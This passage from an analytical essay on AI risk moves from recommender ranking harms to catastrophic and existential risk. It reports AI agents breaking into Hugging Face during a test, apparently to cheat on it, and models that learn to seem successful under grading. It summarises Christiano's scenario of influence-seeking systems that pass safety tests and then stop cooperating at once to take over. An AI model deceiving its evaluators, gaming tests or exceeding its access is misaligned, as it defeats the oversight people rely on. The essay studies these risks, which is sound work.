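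The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a broader kind of continuity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. They think the more likely harms come from people and organisations that use AI to advance their own interests, and that AI mainly amplifies problems society already has. They also doubt that anyone would give real power to a machine that takes its goal too literally, since it would first have to perform well in less important work.

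Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the same year in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people were taking up AI much faster than earlier inventions, and that AI could speed up its own development, which electricity could not. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports each side. The agents did serious damage during a test, before anybody had decided to trust them with important work, so the trial period did not provide the protection that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires. But the failures that let it happen, such as weak safeguards and an alert that staff didn't act on, would be familiar to industrial accident investigators.

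### Who should change

People who make the institutional argument often conclude both that the harm isn't new and that reformers should concentrate on the company and leave the algorithm alone. In a passage from his BuzzFeed essay, quoted in the MetaFilter thread *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), Chiang finds it ironic that people want to give future AIs good goals when society did nothing to align Facebook's and Amazon's goals with the public good. He thinks regulating industry is just less fun to think about.

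The second conclusion doesn't depend on the first. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it. Hardly anyone had expected a sedative to do this, and no older form of carelessness had produced such an epidemic. Lawmakers still responded by requiring drug companies to provide much better evidence before selling a new medicine. The companies chose what to sell, profited from it and were able to run the tests, and these were good reasons to regulate them however new the injury was.

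The same reasons apply to a platform. Even if everyone agreed that the ranker's vaccine rumour was a new kind of harm, the company would still have chosen the objective and could still change it. In his later essay *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (2023), Chiang writes that a company can evade responsibility by saying that it only does what the algorithm says, although it commissioned the algorithm. This point also needs no analogy between companies and machines.

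Even if a harm is old, it doesn't follow that a single company is the right target. Suppose two platforms each earn $10 billion a year, and a gentler ranking would cost each $1 billion. If only one adopts it, that platform also loses $3 billion in advertising to its competitor, leaving it with $6 billion and the competitor with $13 billion. Neither will change alone, however decent its managers are, but a rule that binds both would leave each with $9 billion. Young similarly thought that everyone who contributes to structural injustice shares a responsibility to change it together, and that those with more power have to do more.

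Wells Fargo also suggests that a reformer might change a company's targets, not just its staff. The bank dismissed people for years but kept its sales targets, so their replacements had the same reason to cheat. It dropped the targets for branch staff only in October 2016, after the penalties. A platform that deletes harmful posts one at a time but leaves its ranking weights alone is repeating the bank's mistake. PYMNTS quotes an official warning that incentive programmes carry serious risks "if not monitored carefully", which could also apply to a ranking objective. But a ranking objective would be harder to monitor. The bank could question employees who knew which accounts were false, whereas a platform might have nobody to ask and would have to run experiments to find out which of its recommendations had done harm.

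## From recommender systems to catastrophic risk

If a platform runs an experiment and finds that its ranking did harm, it can still change the ranking. A catastrophe, meaning a harm so large that a society might never recover from it, would leave no chance to correct the mistake. The most extreme cases are *existential risks*, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. No recommender has caused harm close to this scale, but several researchers who study these risks use recommenders as early examples because they already optimise partial objectives for hundreds of millions of people.

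### Sorting risks by their source

People who write about AI risk often divide it into *misuse*, where someone uses a system unethically, and *accident*, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, point out that each category suggests its own remedy. A government can respond to misuse by trying to change the motives of malicious people or keep the technology from them, and to accidents by demanding more care from engineers.

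Zwetsloot and Dafoe add *structure*, for cases where changing any one person's behaviour would leave the risk about as high as before. They mention a theory about the First World War, in which interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but they may have helped to turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The two platforms' problem was also structural, because neither could adopt a gentler ranking alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

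The label also affects who gets blamed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, writes in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas calling a harm "structural" suggests that nobody in particular is at fault.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms by accountability, using a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. If no single group is mainly accountable, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility. If one group is mainly accountable, the next questions are whether it expected a major impact on society, whether it expected a substantial risk, and whether it intended harm. The first "no" determines the type, which is "bigger than expected", "worse than expected" or "willful indifference", respectively. Creators who intended harm are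 classified as either criminals or states.

The largest scheme comes from Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database at MIT that they keep updating. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The researchers coded most of them by who or what causes the risk, whether the outcome is expected, and when it occurs:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
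| Entity | AI 42% | Human 38% | Both together, or unclear 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35% | Unintentional 35% | Unclear, about 30% |
| Timing | After deployment 62% | Before deployment 13% | Both, or unclear 25% |

These shares measure what the frameworks list, not how likely or severe the risks are. The breakdown is different for reported incidents, about half of which had an intentional cause, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*. The largest group involved malicious actors, mostly committing fraud or manipulating particular people. But these reports are voluntary, and a language model classified them. They probably undercount harm from optimisers, because someone who loses money to a faked video usually finds out, while a parent who believed a rumour in a feed may never learn that a ranker helped put it there.

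### One rumour in three schemes

The vaccine rumour shows where the schemes disagree. All the versions in this table occur after deployment.

| | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Critch and Russell | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranker promotes the rumour and nobody at the company knows | Accident | Worse than expected | AI, unintentional |
| Staff find out and keep the reply weight | Misuse, or structure if competition leaves them little choice | Willful indifference | Human, intentional |
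| A propagandist writes the rumour to attract replies, and the company doesn't know | Misuse | Worse than expected | Human, intentional |

If staff keep the weight knowing it causes harm, whether that harm is intentional depends on the definition. In the MIT database, Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even if the company doesn't want anyone to fall ill. Critch and Russell count harm as intentional only if the creators mean to do it. The cause test depends on whether anybody wanted or foresaw the harm, so it agrees with the MIT database.

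Critch and Russell ask only about the technology's creators, and the propagandist didn't create the ranker. Their scheme therefore directs a regulator to the platform, while "misuse" directs the police to the propagandist. A government would probably want to look at both. In Myanmar, for example, the army ran its campaign on a feed that Facebook controlled.

The labels don't fit even the simplest version well. The ranker was built to find posts that attract replies, and it did, so "accident" wrongly suggests a malfunction. A more reliable ranker would have promoted the rumour just as much. The software picked the post, but people set the weight and other people wrote the replies. Slattery and colleagues accept that assigning a risk to either humans or AI simplifies cases like this.

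### The argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting something much worse than a rumour has four premises:

1. Optimising an incomplete objective causes harm.
2. The harm grows with the optimiser's capability and reach.
3. Capability and reach are both growing.
4. People correct the harm more slowly than it grows.

The harm could keep growing but level off before it becomes catastrophic. In the example with ten units of effort, the feed's value to readers could never fall below 3.16. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that nothing stops the harm short of catastrophe. The harm from a feed is limited because its users have other sources of information and only so many hours in a day, and because the ranker can only put posts in order. Software that hires people, moves money or runs a power station has fewer such limits.

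Evidence from recommenders supports a modest form of the first premise. Twitter's ranking showed people political posts they wanted less than those in a chronological feed, but they slightly preferred the ranked feed overall. So a partial objective can do harm without making everything worse. There are signs that the premise also applies to more capable systems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes much of the bad behaviour of current AI models to how developers grade them on tasks that are hard to check, though this is an informed opinion rather than an experimental result. Under such grading, models learn to seem successful, and training their character has not fixed this in practice.

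The second premise combines a claim about reach with a claim about capability. More reach means more harm if each user runs the same risk. Simulations support the claim about capability, because recommenders that planned ahead served users' original preferences worse than one-step rankers did. Field experiments mostly compare ranked feeds with unranked ones, or one objective with another, so they don't measure how a more capable ranker with the same objective would affect people.

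Recommender systems provide little evidence about the third premise. The largest platforms already reach a large share of internet users, so most further growth in the reach of automated optimisation has to come from software that makes other kinds of decisions. Evidence about that software has to come from studying it directly.

The fourth premise compares two rates, and a small difference between them can determine whether a harm grows or shrinks. If a harm grows by 50% a year and people then remove 40% of it, it shrinks by a tenth each year overall. If they remove only 25%, it grows by an eighth each year and is ten times as large after about twenty years.

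Recommenders are slow to correct because deciding to act takes time, even though the engineering can be quick. X reportedly adjusted one ranking weight four times soon after publishing it, while the European Commission opened its case against TikTok in 2024 and had reached only preliminary findings by November 2026. A company could still switch its ranker off immediately and lose nothing but money. For the catastrophic conclusion to follow, people would have to be unable to correct the system because it resists them, they no longer understand it, or too much depends on it, and this has not happened with any recommender.

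### Catastrophe through measurement

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tries to explain how people could get into that position. He describes one slow route to catastrophe and one sudden one.

On the slow route, machine learning widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Software can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which work, but it can't learn this way to help him decide whether she deserves his vote, because nobody can score the result. Police forces that used such software to reduce complaints and make people feel safer could end up suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. At first people would notice and choose better measures. But as the world grew more complicated, they would need software to find those measures too, and because that software would also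 be optimising something easy to measure, they would correct problems more slowly.

Christiano's slow route to catastrophe assumes, as *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* observes, that the gap between meeting a measured target and achieving its purpose is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. Wells Fargo's sales targets and China's exaggerated harvest reports show that this gap can be enormous without software. If machine learning doesn't widen it, Christiano's route amounts to the familiar problem with targets, which societies have so far survived. Recommender systems offer some evidence that machine learning does widen it, because a ranking algorithm can search far more options than an editor can to get the same click, but that evidence doesn't establish a general rule.

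The sudden route starts in training. Developers keep whichever version of a system performs best, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, because good performance gets it deployed. Tests for good behaviour may reward only systems that are good at seeming harmless. Such systems would be useful for years. Then, during a war or a natural disaster, many might stop cooperating at once, when people were too weak to restore control. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. A one-step ranker is no evidence either way, because it doesn't plan. However, language models share errors, which suggests that automated systems could fail together.

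One reply to the essay objects that readers may picture a catastrophe without violence, when AI systems in these stories could keep control only by commanding military force that people couldn't overcome. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says AI could scheme deliberately, but he thinks a more likely danger is a world where very few people understand the most important fields.

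### Catastrophe through accumulation

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risks, in which one superintelligent system abruptly causes the disaster, from *accumulative* ones. In accumulative risks, many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. The danger can be hard to see beforehand. For example, if a society can absorb shocks of up to size 100 and loses four points of that capacity a year, it can withstand a shock of size 50 after twelve years but not after thirteen.

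Her example is set in 2040. Manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and lost rights have built up for years when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news start to riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Recommenders contribute to the manipulation, so social harms that experiments can measure become part of the same problem as extinction risks, which experiments can't measure.

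Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. That explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent, and the world did recover from COVID-19. She also considers the objection that nobody could predict how so many causes would interact. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and proposes monitoring and simulations. Until somebody identifies a warning sign in advance, though, it is hard to distinguish a society on its way to collapse from one in temporary difficulty.

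*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that requires neither an AI rebellion nor a final shock. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour. If a government got 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike would cost it most of that money, so it would have to listen to the strikers. If AI did most of the work and taxes on wages supplied only 10% of revenue, the government could ignore the strike.

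Competition would push institutions in this direction, because companies and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind. The newly rich AI businesses could then pay for political influence and shape public opinion, which would make the change harder to resist. People might end up comfortable but powerless, or unable to afford food and land that automated businesses could use more profitably. Critch and Russell describe a similar outcome, a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another and so no longer depend on people's wellbeing.

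The risk Kulveit and colleagues describe is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, and they say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not prevent it. Recommenders play a small part in their argument. Recommenders have already taken over some choices about what to buy, and artists cater to ranking algorithms much as they might one day cater to AI audiences. But the central mechanism depends on machines replacing human labour, and recommender feeds do not replace it.

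Jedlička (2026) makes the main objection to both gradual accounts in *Why do we need social singularity*. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, for example through the lawsuits and regulations that platforms now face.

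Jedlička somewhat overstates his case. Kasirzadeh's diagram of a gradual collapse includes partial recoveries, and she asks when corrective feedback would stop being enough. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance, but expect it to weaken as people lose their economic importance. The dispute is largely about timing, since opposition that forms while employers still need workers has much more bargaining power. Jedlička does not promise a safer future, either. He thinks the most serious disruptions may come from how societies react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

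### Whether feeds weaken the response to other dangers

A recommender might also contribute to a catastrophe without causing it. The philosopher Toby Ord calls anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe a *risk factor*. Feeds would be a risk factor if they distracted people from serious dangers or led them to distrust experts who warn about them.

Even a small effect would matter. If a severe pandemic starts in one year out of a hundred, and societies fail to contain one in ten, the chance of at least one uncontained pandemic in a century is about 9.5%. If feeds raised the failure rate from 10% to 12%, that chance would rise to about 11.3%, and the response to other dangers might suffer as well. But the two-point increase is invented, and the claim depends on the real number.

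Commenters on *Are social media algorithms an existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, suspect that people exaggerate the dangers of fake news, and ask for evidence on whether citizens' knowledge has changed since social media began. Experiments so far give little support to the claim that social media makes people less informed. People who left Facebook knew less about the news, and six months of alternative rankings had no detectable effect on what people knew. But knowledge may be the wrong measure, because someone can know that a hurricane is coming and still refuse to leave.

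A better test would measure what people do. Before a measles vaccination campaign, a platform could give some towns a feed that relies less on engagement, then compare their vaccination records with those of towns that kept the current feed. Measles spreads easily once fewer than about 95% of people are immune, so even a fall from 95% to 94% would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 8,000 children in each group if families decided independently, and many more if neighbours influence one another. They should still assign whole towns rather than individual families, because a parent who sees a rumour in her feed can repeat it to friends who have a different feed.

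If the towns had equal vaccination rates, and similar trials before storms and floods also found no difference, the risk-factor claim would be much weaker. Engagement ranking might even help, since true alarming news also attracts replies. No trial could include a real catastrophe, so someone would still have to judge whether people respond to large dangers as they do to small ones.

### What changes for a risk assessor

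An analyst estimating the risk of a deliberate attack asks who wants to carry one out, whether they have the means and what might deter them. Suppose twenty groups would like to shut down a hospital's computers. Each has a 5% chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds, so there is an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year. If heavier sentences halve the number of attempts, that average falls to 0.05.

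The questions used to assess harm caused by people are of little use for a program that schedules surgical operations. For example, 500 hospitals might use the same program, which maximises the number of operations per day and so tends to postpone long and difficult ones. If each year there is a 2% chance that an update makes it do this dangerously often in every hospital at once, an average of ten hospitals a year are affected, although in 49 years out of 50 none are. Estimating this risk requires knowing what the objective leaves out, how strongly the program optimises for it, how many hospitals share the program and how soon a doctor would notice. Penalties can't deter the program, but they can make the supplier test its updates.

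A good safety record is also weaker evidence of safety when hospitals share the same faults. Ten years without a failure in 500 hospitals provide 5,000 observations if the hospitals fail independently. At the 95% confidence level, that rules out a yearly chance of failure above about 0.06%. If any fault would affect all the hospitals at once, the same record provides only ten observations and rules out only chances above about 26%.

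Thinking like an attacker still helps, because an optimiser can find a loophole that a criminal would also look for. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face would not have been on any list of hostile groups, but an analyst who asked how to cheat on the agents' test might have foreseen the attempt.

The two kinds of estimate combine when people attack or exploit an optimiser. Suppose one in ten successful attacks gets into the supplier's scheduling program instead of one hospital's computers. Such a break-in happens only once a century on average, but it affects 500 hospitals, so it adds five hospitals a year to the expected total. All the other attacks add 0.09. An analyst who assessed the attackers and the program separately and added the results would miss nearly all of this harm. Deterrence helps again here, and so does using a variety of suppliers. If five suppliers each served 100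 hospitals, a break-in at one would affect a fifth as many hospitals, though attackers could pick the supplier with the weakest defences.
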